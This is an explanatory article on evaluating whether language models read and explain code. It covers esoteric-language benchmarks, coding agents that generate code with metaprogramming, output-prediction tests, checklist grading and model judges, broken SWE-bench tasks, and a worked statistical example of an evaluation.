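- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values.
- Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and the program can run through them in any direction.
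- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

All five languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but public code in them is scarce. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

This Brainfuck program adds 2 and 3:

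```text
++>+++[<+>-]
```

The first two plus signs set the first cell to 2. The `>` moves to the second cell, and three more plus signs set it to 3. The part in brackets repeats until the second cell reaches zero, each time adding 1 to the first cell and taking 1 from the second. The first cell ends up holding 5.

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They gave five models the documentation for each language and asked for programs. Each program had to pass six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the five esoteric languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of running its program and try again up to five times. No model solved any problem outside the easiest 20 in these languages, and giving the models three worked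 examples raised the average score by only 0.8 points.

GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs often ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before they started running. For instance, it put visible characters in Whitespace programs and let speakers in Shakespeare programs talk before introducing them.

### Are the languages just hard?

These languages are difficult by design, so a low score may be weak evidence about training data. jaseg (2026) objected in a social media post that the researchers never checked how much harder these languages make the problems for people. Most programmers would struggle to write a sorting program in Brainfuck, even with the manual open, but that wouldn't show that they had merely memorised Python.

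Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce leading models to such low scores. AI systems have solved Olympiad mathematics problems and made progress on open research questions, and models do well in Rust and other languages less common than Python. They argue that scores fall this low only when a problem is difficult and the language is rare in the training data.

The mathematics comparison doesn't answer the objection well, because a model that can prove a hard theorem may still be bad at keeping track of hundreds of memory cells, just as a mathematician might be. Rust is a better comparison, but its designers meant people to use it, and it has named variables and functions like other mainstream languages. Sharma and Chopra attribute the benchmark's difficulty more to the exotic syntax than to the shortage of training data. They also concede that settling the question would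 take an invented language of matched difficulty, included in the training data in controlled amounts.

PLSemanticsBench comes closer to this design. Its swapped language is no more complicated than the normal one, so the difference between a model's scores on the two is better evidence of habit than the difference between its scores on Python and Brainfuck.

EsoLang-Bench also tests writing code, which a model can fail at even if it reads the language well. A model might correctly explain the addition program above and still be unable to write one that sorts a list. In a Brainfuck reading test, the model would get a program and have to state what the first cell contains when the program ends.

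### Agents that can run their code

In March 2026, the highest score in any single language on the *EsoLang-Bench* project site was 13.8%, achieved by the coding agent Codex in Brainfuck with access to tools. By June, Codex with GPT-5.4 had solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026).

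They gave six agents the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. Each agent worked through all the problems for a language in one session. It could keep files from earlier problems, run its code any number of times, and submit each solution to hidden tests up to three times.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
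|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

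The six models are within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python, but up to 88 points apart in the unfamiliar languages. GPT-5.4 solved none of the Whitespace problems in the earlier study but got a perfect score as an agent. This shows that the zero came from the test conditions rather than a fixed limit on what the model could do in a rare language.

The ability to run code helped only some of the agents. When the researchers raised the limit on test runs per problem from three to unlimited, Claude Opus 4.6 improved in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near zero.

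The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Nobody had suggested this technique, called metaprogramming, to them. On one problem, Claude Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. The Python program could name memory cells and reuse parts that worked, so the model didn't have to track every position itself.

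The researchers then banned generators, and the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Claude Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The generators didn't have to be written in Python. With generators in JavaScript and Rust, Claude Opus solved 63 and 55 problems respectively, and GPT-5.4 solved 77 and 79.

The habit extends beyond joke languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compared coding agents in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found that they also avoided working directly in unfamiliar languages by first working out a solution in Python.

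### Does generating the code count as understanding the language?

An agent that writes a working Brainfuck generator arguably understands the language, because it has to know what each command does and how the commands combine. Human programmers use tools like this too, and people who write compilers, which translate one language into another, usually understand the target language very well.

But an agent needs much of that knowledge only once. After it has written a reliable function for adding two cells, it can solve later problems by thinking mostly in Python. It can also correct a mistaken idea about the language by trial and error, so a working function doesn't prove that it understood the documentation.

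Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this second view. They gave three weaker models either written advice to build a generator or a small set of working helper functions taken mainly from Claude Opus's sessions. The helpers included no solutions to the problems. These are the numbers of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| Model | No help | Written advice | Helper functions |
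|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

Claude Sonnet's score rose to match Claude Opus's with the helpers, but Sonnet probably didn't get better at reading Brainfuck, since the helpers handled most of the Brainfuck for it. A high score on this test is therefore good evidence that an agent can make an unfamiliar language usable, but only moderate evidence that it could explain a program in that language.

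The scores without generators are more relevant to reading. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still solved about a third of the Brainfuck problems by hand, so they had learned or already knew a fair amount about the language. Some of that knowledge could be recall, because Brainfuck has been public for decades and simple programs in it are easy to find.

No scores seem to be public for models released since these studies. Running the strongest newer models as agents would reveal little, because GPT-5.4 had already solved 319 of the 320 problems. Tests without tools, or with swapped operators and long programs, leave more room for improvement.

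### Real languages that few people use

Testing models on a rare language made for practical work avoids the objection that esoteric languages are hard on purpose. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a language for manipulating mathematical expressions. Without documentation, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a valid program on either of two sets of tasks. The newer GLM-5.3 completed 46.9% of a third set, whose self-contained problems depended less on FORM's peculiarities.

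This is another closed-book control. It suggests the models knew little about writing FORM, so a good explanation of a FORM program, with the manual in the prompt, would probably depend on the manual and the program. The 46.9% is a reason to run the control on the actual questions, since models evidently knew enough FORM for some tasks.

Models can make up for much of the knowledge they lack by reading documentation and experimenting. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned Cangjie, another little-known language, by consulting its documentation and running code. The agent did significantly better than models given extra training on the language or relevant documentation in their prompts.

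### When to use a new language in a demonstration

These tests are useful to evaluators who want to know whether a model will follow written rules when they conflict with the patterns it learned in training. They are also useful to a company that has its own programming language or configuration format and plans to give a model the manual.

Tests that use unfamiliar languages or redefined symbols provide little evidence of how well a model explains ordinary code it hasn't seen. A company's billing system is probably written in Java or Python, where a plus sign has its usual meaning. The hard part of explaining it is working out what the system is for and how its files depend on each other. A model could do that well but fail to follow redefined operators, or the reverse.

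An evaluator who wants to test rule-following can start with a program of five to ten lines, swap one or two pairs of operators, and run it under the new rules to get the correct answer. It helps to choose numbers for which the usual meanings give a different result, and to ask the model for the value of each variable after every line as well as for an explanation. Repeating the test with normal symbols, and again with new ones, shows whether the model failed out of habit or because it had trouble following the program at all.

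The prompt should state each rule explicitly. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 implemented every rule stated explicitly in the prompt, but were less reliable when they had to infer a rule from the expected results of tests.

To test whether a model can discover a language's rules, an evaluator can invent a language and keep it private. CaseysEvals' *EsoBench* (2025) does this with a language of 22 characters that has no "if" statement. A model sees one example program and its output, then has up to 50 messages to experiment and solve a problem. It earns 100 points for a correct first attempt and 2 points fewer for each further attempt. The score measures how efficiently a model investigates a language, so *EsoBench* is a poor test of reading alone.

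The model should not be able to run code during a reading test. Otherwise it could write a short Python program that applies the new rules and report the result without following the original program. The evaluator should also give the same rules and questions to a few programmers, because a model's mistakes mean much less if people make just as many.

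## Asking and grading questions about code

"Explain this code" is a weak test because almost any answer will contain something true. A question with a definite answer is harder to answer correctly from vague knowledge, and the tester can check the answer by running the program.

The function below follows a made-up rule, part of which comes from a second file. Its input is a list of non-negative whole numbers. In Python, `//` divides and drops any remainder.

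```python
# settings.py
STREAK = 2
BONUS = STREAK + 3

# tally.py
from settings import BONUS

def tally(marks):
    total = last = 0
    for m in marks:
        if m > last:
            total += m - last                  # A
        elif m == last:
            total += BONUS                     # B
        else:
            total = total // (last - m - 1)    # C
        last = m
    return total
```

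| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What does `tally([4, 7, 7, 2])` return? | 3. The total goes from 4 to 7 to 12, and line C divides it by 4. |
| Find an input | Which two marks, the second lower than the first, make the function return 4? | `[8, 5]`, `[4, 2]` and many others |
| Say which lines run | In what order do lines A, B and C run for `[6, 1, 3]`? | A, C, A. Line B never runs. |
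| Name the case that breaks it | When does the function crash? | When a mark is exactly 1 lower than the one before, as in `[3, 2]`. Line C then divides by zero. |
| Trace a value across files | If `STREAK` were 6, what would `tally([4, 7, 7, 2])` return? | 4. `BONUS` becomes 9, so the total reaches 16 before line C divides it by 4. |
| Remove a line | Without `last = m`, what would `tally([4, 7, 7, 2])` return? | 20. The function would compare every mark with 0 and add them all up. |

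The input question has many correct answers, so the tester has to run whatever list the model suggests. The question about crashes works well here because the stock answer is an empty list, and `tally([])` returns 0 instead of crashing.

Questions with few possible answers are easy to get right by guessing. A model that guesses at random has a 50% chance of being right about whether line B runs for `[6, 1, 3]`, but only a 1 in 27 chance of being right about the order of the lines.

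Questions can also cover the intermediate steps of a program's execution. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a benchmark called REval, with questions about whether a particular line runs, what value a variable holds after a line, and which line runs next.

### CRUXEval and its successors

CRUXEval, the benchmark of short Python functions mentioned earlier, made output and input prediction a standard test. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, had the model Code Llama write about 102,000 functions that used common Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They kept only functions that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes, then picked 800 at random. Here is one of them:

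```python
def f(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The function first calls `rstrip("a")`, which removes every `a` from the end of a string, and then does the same for `e`. Given `"xxxxaaee"`, it returns `"xxxxaa"`, because the string doesn't end in `a` and only the two `e`s are removed. GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, as if the two steps ran in the opposite order. When asked for an input that would produce `"xxxxaa"`, it suggested `"xxxxaae"`. The graders marked this correct because they accepted any input that gave the right output.

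GPT-4 did best on CRUXEval in 2024, with 81% on outputs and 75% on inputs when it wrote out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues also found that models that were better at writing code weren't always better at following it. Two models trained on data from GPT models scored more than 20 points above Code Llama on HumanEval, a code-writing test, but had no similar lead on CRUXEval.

In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, leading models scored up to 99.2% on the original CRUXEval functions, though the problems had been public since January 2024. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% for a model that Meta trained on records of running programs. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Models process text as tokens rather than letters, which may partly explain the difference. A tester who doesn't want to measure spelling can use functions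 that return numbers.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. The test has 400 cases, each with the same four kinds of question, and the models could not run code. In one case, the program processes a string of zeros and ones, with a short input of 5 characters and a long one of 1,002. Models had to predict the output for each input and, for the long one, the values of three variables after 501 rounds of the loop and again when the loop ended.

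| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The gap between the two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than most gaps between models, so anyone reporting a score should say how much reasoning the model could do before answering.

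The drop from short to long runs is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues point out that a longer input can also lead to different branches and larger numbers, so length may not be the only cause. Few programmers could also follow 1,002 rounds by hand without a mistake. The 93.0% on short runs is better evidence of whether a model reads the code, and it is a strong result for programs this complicated.

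Developers can also train models directly to predict output. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta added records of running Python programs to a small model's training data. The model's CRUXEval score rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score for fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. A high score on output prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model can do other work with code, including explaining what the code is for.

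### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can misread a function and still predict its output correctly. A model that overlooked the `- 1` in line C of `tally` would still correctly predict that `tally([3, 0])` returns 1, because `3 // 2` and `3 // 3` are both 1.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, measured how often this happens. Nine models predicted the outputs of 479 programs from LiveCodeBench and explained their reasoning. Experts then labelled the explanation behind every correct prediction, without knowing which model had written it. To count as sound, an explanation had to describe correctly how the program got from the input to the output. Three experts labelled each one and settled any disagreements. A revised version of the paper adds GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3:

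| Model | Correct predictions | Share of those with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% |

A correct output was poor evidence of correct reasoning in small, older models, but this problem had almost disappeared in the two leading models, at least on these programs. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska caution that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Coder may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which was released before those models.

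The true rates for the weaker models may be even higher, because even experts can overlook a false step when the conclusion is right. Two of the explanations that the paper presents as sound contain mistakes. In one, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. It gave the correct total, 7, but left out 3 when it listed the numbers. In the other, Granite Code had to say whether "a" is an acronym of "an" and "apple". It correctly answered no, but said that the words' first letters were "an" instead of "aa".

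Both answers were also second attempts. Most of the models could try up to five times and were told each time they got the answer wrong. Granite Code had first answered yes, so the only answer left was no. A tester should count only the first answer to a yes-or-no question.

The paper's other main result is that harmless rewrites lowered scores by up to 70 points, but this may overstate their effect. After a rewrite that moved the last rounds of a loop outside it, GPT-5.2 scored 29.0% and Gemini 3 scored 29.6%. Such similar scores would make sense if only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop and the rest counted as failures. In that case, a perfect model would also have scored about 30%.

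The simplest way to guard against lucky answers is to choose an input for which likely misreadings give different outputs, as with the swapped operators. `tally([4, 7, 7, 2])` is better than `tally([3, 0])` because a model that overlooked the `- 1` in the first case would answer 2 instead of 3. Asking for the total after each mark makes a lucky answer even less likely.

### Grading an explanation in plain English

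Some questions, such as what a billing system is for, need an answer in prose. Scores based on shared words, such as BLEU, are a poor way to grade these answers. Suppose the reference explanation for `tally` is "When a mark falls, the function divides the total by the size of the fall minus one." Replacing "divides" with "multiplies" makes the sentence false but leaves 16 of its 17 words unchanged. The correct statement "A drop of 5 cuts the running sum to a quarter" shares only "a", "of" and "the" with the reference.

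Another approach is to rebuild the code from the explanation:

1. Give the explanation, without the code, to a second model or a programmer.
2. Ask them to write a function that behaves as described.
3. Run the original and the rebuilt function on the same inputs, and count how often the outputs match.

Rebuilding code from an explanation tests whether the explanation contains enough correct detail, but the score also depends on whoever rebuilds the code. They may make mistakes or fill gaps in a vague explanation from memory, especially if it names a famous algorithm. An explanation that restates every line in English would also score well, even if it left out the code's purpose.

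Two extra runs show how much of the score comes from the rebuilder. In one, the rebuilder gets only the function's name and inputs. In the other, it gets a correct explanation by someone who knows the code. The tester can then place the model's score between the two:

share of detail conveyed = (model's score − name-only score) ÷ (expert's score − name-only score)

If the three scores were 76%, 20% and 90%, the model's explanation would have conveyed (76 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 80%, of the detail that the expert's did.

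A checklist of required facts is usually more practical. The tester writes it before seeing any answers. For `tally`, it could award one point for each of these facts:

- The function compares each mark with the one before it, starting from 0.
- If the mark is higher, it adds the increase to the total.
- If the mark is the same, it adds 5.
- If the mark is lower, it divides the total by one less than the fall.
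- It crashes if a mark falls by exactly 1.

A model might write, "The function calculates a running score that rewards improvement and consistency, and reduces the total after a decline." This explanation reads well but would earn no points. It is also wrong about a fall of 2, which divides the total by 1 and leaves it unchanged. Grading only against a list of required facts would miss that mistake, so the tester should also deduct points for false statements.

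### Real developers' questions in RepoProbe

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used checklists to grade answers to 500 questions that developers had asked on GitHub Discussions about 50 public projects. Bug reports often include an error message that points to the right file, but these questions usually don't.

The researchers began with 5,233 answered threads from projects created since the start of 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 selected those about understanding code, added any necessary information from linked pages, and turned each accepted answer into a checklist. Automatic checks left 1,107 candidates. Experts discarded more than half of these, mostly because the questions didn't require real understanding of the project.

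Each checklist has one to four facts worth 9 points in total. A tenth point is for clarity, and an answer loses it if it is incoherent or contains serious inventions. Twenty models explored the projects using the coding tool Claude Code. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Total | Facts | Clarity | Answers with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 60.3% | 84.7% | 26.0% |
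| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1% | 60.2% | 79.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 57.6% | 85.6% | 24.2% |
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 52.9% | 72.2% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 27.3% | 26.1% | 39.3% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest total, but even the best models earned full marks on only about a quarter of the questions. All 20 models scored higher for clarity than for facts. The size of that gap means little, because clarity is a single pass-or-fail point that is fairly easy to earn.

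A model judge sorted the low-scoring answers from three of the models by type of failure. On average, 32.7% found the right code but misread it, 28.2% were vague or incomplete, and 18.9% missed relevant files. Only 3.7% referred to things that didn't exist. Another 15.8% proposed changes instead of explaining the code, which Yang and colleagues call edit bias.

In the main example of edit bias, a user asked for a setting to choose where a program saves its logs. The user wanted it because Windows had refused permission to create a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, but the program would still have crashed. The maintainer solved the problem by copying the file instead of linking to it. GPT-5.2 earned no points for the facts.

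Marking that answer down was fair, but one checklist item required the maintainer's particular solution. An answer that identified the permission problem and suggested skipping the link would have lost that point, while a model that remembered the public thread could have earned it. The experiments had no closed-book control, so the scores don't show how much the models already knew.

### How far to trust a model judge

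Model judges make large evaluations affordable, but they may reward fluent writing. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, answers written without access to the code still earned high marks for clarity and relevance, and in *Code-QA-Bench* they earned high marks for specificity.

Checklists can make a judge stricter and more consistent. Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers from three models five times, both with a checklist and with an ordinary set of five overall ratings. Scores from the overall ratings were 14 to 17 percentage points higher and varied more between runs, with standard deviations of 2.9 to 3.5 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.4 for the checklist. With the overall ratings, one answer received 50% in one run and 90% in another because the judge first treated a claim as an error and then as a helpful detail. Another answer received 80% twice, but the judge criticized it once for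 having too little detail and once for having too much. With the checklist, that answer received 30%, for the same reasons in all five runs.

These results show that checklists make grading more consistent, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. Yang and colleagues did not compare the judge's marks with human marks, and the judge model had also written the checklists.

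In *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, Andersson and Wang (2026) collected 240 explanations from three models, covering Python code and software requirements, and asked people and a model judge to rate selected pairs. The people and the judge did not always agree on quality. The sample was small and the judge rated each pair only once, so the study can't show how often model judges are wrong in general.

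A tester can measure this for a particular judge by having two programmers grade about 100 answers with the same checklist, without seeing the judge's marks or each other's. The sample should include some well-written wrong answers and some clumsy correct ones. Here is a hypothetical result, after the programmers have settled their differences:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers pass | 55 | 5 |
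| Programmers fail | 15 | 25 |

The judge agrees with the programmers on 80 of the 100 answers, which sounds good. But it passes 15 of the 40 answers that they failed, or 37.5%. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. The programmers pass 60% of the answers and the judge passes 70%, so they would agree 54% of the time even if their decisions were unrelated (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

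kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For a demonstration with only a few questions, having people grade every answer is simpler.

### Answer keys that reward recall

A faulty answer key can favour a model that remembers the original project over one that reads the code. Suppose a programmer changes the `late_fee` function shown earlier to charge 3% a month but forgets to update the 2% rate in its description. If the tester takes the answer from the description, they will pass a model that recalls the published documentation and fail one that reads the code correctly.

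Coding benchmarks have a similar problem when their tests depend on a name that the task never gives. For example, a task in SWE-bench Pro requires a new function called `get_best_parsable_locale`. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) points out that an agent that isn't told the name can write a correct function and still fail only because it chose a different name. An agent that remembered the original project could choose the right one.

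Of the 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% were affected by unstated function names and 18.8% had tests for unrelated features, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026).

The audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its support for SWE-bench Pro in July 2026 covered all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated those tasks under human supervision and found 200 broken ones, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this process identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. It describes four kinds of fault:

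- The tests demand details of the solution that the task doesn't specify.
- The task leaves out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The task points towards the wrong behaviour.

The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points come from broken tasks. Recall could explain some of the passes on broken tasks, but so could lenient tests and lucky guesses.

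*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of model judges to look for tests that demand more than the task states. The panel flagged 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such problems. These rates are approximate because the judges' kappa was only about 0.6, and that measures their agreement with each other rather than with people.

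*Relic* (2026) offers the sensible rule that a tester may hide the test cases but not the requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON files, the tester can fairly test it on a hidden JSON file but not on a file in another format. *BackendForge* (2026) applies a similar rule by having an AI agent reject any test that the visible specification doesn't support.

Some requirements can go unstated because a competent reader will infer them. *TestJack* (2026) treats an unstated requirement as ambiguous if more than half of the attempts miss it. It acknowledges that this rule can fail when models misread a clear task in the same way.

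Stating too much in a task can give away the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* recommends revealing only the new names that the code and its tests share, along with their location and the form of any function call. On 131 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, this averaged 1.2 names per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks. With longer lists, averaging up to 17.2 names per task, it solved between 70.2% and 72.5%, so most of the extra names seem unnecessary.

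When a question asks for an explanation, a programmer who doesn't know the project can check the answer key by finding the lines of code that support each item. If no line supports an item, the tester should remove the item or add the missing information to the question.

### Reading code and running it

A model that can run code can call `tally([4, 7, 7, 2])` and report the result. A correct answer then shows that the model can use its tools to find out how a program behaves, which is useful but isn't evidence that it read the code. A tester who wants to measure both abilities should test the model with and without code execution and report the scores separately.

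*Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces puzzles designed to require reasoning even when the model has tools. Each puzzle is a program with missing names, numbers and operators. The model has to fill the gaps so that the program returns a given result and its parts run in a given order. It can't run the program until it has filled the gaps, and there are usually too many combinations to try them all. Even a toy example has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are correct.

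Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had up to an hour per puzzle and could use any tool. They solved 39% to 77% of the small puzzles, and the best solved 54% of the large ones. Because the generator makes new puzzles on demand, the models could not have memorised the solutions. But they could write search programs to help, so the scores measure skill at solving problems with code as well as skill at reading it.

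Whichever tools the model has, the test environment must not contain the answer, because a model that finds it there doesn't need to read or run the code. Before the test, someone should check everything the model can access.

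## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

Suppose a team that writes software for a parcel company asks a model to explain a textbook rate limiter, code that restricts how many requests a user can make in a given time. The usual method gives each user a bucket of tokens that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and the limiter refuses requests when the bucket is empty. The model's explanation is excellent, and the team now wants to know whether the model can explain the company's own code, which has never been public. The team and its data are invented.

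### Stating a claim that could turn out to be false

"The model understands our code" is too vague to test. Defining what a test is meant to measure is the first recommendation in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmark design. The team settles on this claim:

*Given one of our functions and any code it depends on, the model correctly explains what the function does and what it returns, even if the function does something unusual.*

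A random sample of functions can show whether the explanations are usually right. To test whether they stay right when the code is unusual, the team also needs a copy of each function with one edit that changes its behaviour. The claim covers functions of up to 80 lines, so the evaluation will not show whether the model can explain how the parts of the whole system work together.

### Choosing 60 functions

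The team's code has 30 modules, each handling one part of the business, and the team picks two functions at random from each. Taking ten functions from each of six modules would be easier but less informative, because functions in the same module tend to resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests a standard formula for this loss of precision:

growth in uncertainty = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

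Here m is the number of test items from each source, and ρ measures how similar the results within a source are, from 0 (no more similar than results from different sources) to 1 (identical). Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.037 for projects in SWE-bench Verified. If ρ were similar for the team's modules, the margin of error for 60 functions would be about 2% wider with two functions per module than with unrelated functions, and about 15% wider with ten per module.

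Near-copies are much worse. In a set of school mathematics problems that Qiu studied, ρ was 0.74 for problems made from the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten. Ten slightly different versions of one billing function would therefore provide little more information than one version.

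Whether 60 is enough depends on the size of the effect the team wants to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning this. For answers that are either right or wrong, it becomes:

pairs needed = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different results − difference²) ÷ difference²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team expects the two results to differ in 30% of pairs, it needs 51 pairs to detect a drop of 20 percentage points and 228 to detect a drop of 10, so 60 pairs are enough only for the larger drop.

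### Writing the twins, questions and grading rules

One of the 60 functions calculates what a customer owes for leaving a parcel at a depot:

```python
# Original
def storage_fee(days, weight):
    fee = max(0, days - 3)
    if weight > 20:
        fee = fee * 2
    return min(fee, 30)

# Edited twin
def storage_fee(days, weight):
    fee = days if days > 3 else 0
    if weight > 20:
        fee = fee * 2
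    return min(fee, 30)
```

In the original, the first three days are always free. In the twin, they are free only if the customer collects the parcel within those three days, so a customer who comes on day 4 pays for all four days. A company could plausibly choose either rule, and both versions run normally.

The team writes one prompt for each function and uses it with both versions. For this function, they ask the model to explain what the code does as written, even if it looks wrong, and to state what `storage_fee(9, 25)` returns. They run the code to confirm that the original returns 12 and the twin returns 18. Two programmers check that each prompt has only one defensible answer and rewrite the four that don't.

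The team fixes the grading rules before testing the model. An answer is correct only if it gives the right return value, includes every fact on a short checklist and says nothing false about the function's behaviour. A refusal counts as wrong. The team also decides in advance that its main result will be the difference between the scores on the originals and the twins, so that nobody can pick the most impressive comparison later.

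### Running the test and grading blind

Each function needs three separate sessions: one with the original, one with the twin, and one without the code as a closed-book control. The team runs all 180 sessions in random order, with web search and code execution turned off.

The team has to choose a temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between attempts. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Pu and colleagues, 2026), another version of the study of edited code described earlier, set it to 0 to make the answers repeatable. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score less precise. The team wants to know how the model will perform in everyday use, so it keeps the normal setting.

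Asking each question several times and averaging the answers' scores is a better way to reduce noise. In an example by Miller, averaging four answers per question halves the variance of the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison on the 164 problems in HumanEval can detect a difference of about 8 points between two models, or 2 to 4 points with averaging. The team is looking for a large difference and can collect only one answer per session.

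Two programmers from another department grade the answers with the code and checked outputs in front of them. They see the answers in random order and don't know which version is the original, because a grader who expected the model to fail on the twins might otherwise read those answers less generously. Khatib and colleagues considered grading by rebuilding the code from each explanation, but decided that mistakes in the rebuilding could hide the effect of a small edit.

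### The results

The model answers 6 of the 60 questions correctly without the code, 57 with the original code and 39 with the edited code. The reading gain on the originals is therefore 95% − 10%, or 85 percentage points. The results for each pair of versions show more than the totals do:

| | Twin correct | Twin wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 37 | 20 | 57 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 |
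| Total | 39 | 21 | 60 |

The score falls 30 percentage points, from 95% to 65%. But the team tested only 60 functions, and another random 60 would have given a somewhat different drop. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty.

To calculate one, the team gives each pair a value: 1 if the model was right only on the original, −1 if it was right only on the twin, and 0 if the two results were the same. The average of the 60 values is (20 − 2) ÷ 60, or 0.30. Their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary, is 0.53. Miller's method then gives the interval:

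standard error = 0.53 ÷ √60 = 0.068

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.068 = 0.17 to 0.43

If the team repeated the evaluation many times with new random functions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true difference for all its functions. The data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 17 to 43 points.

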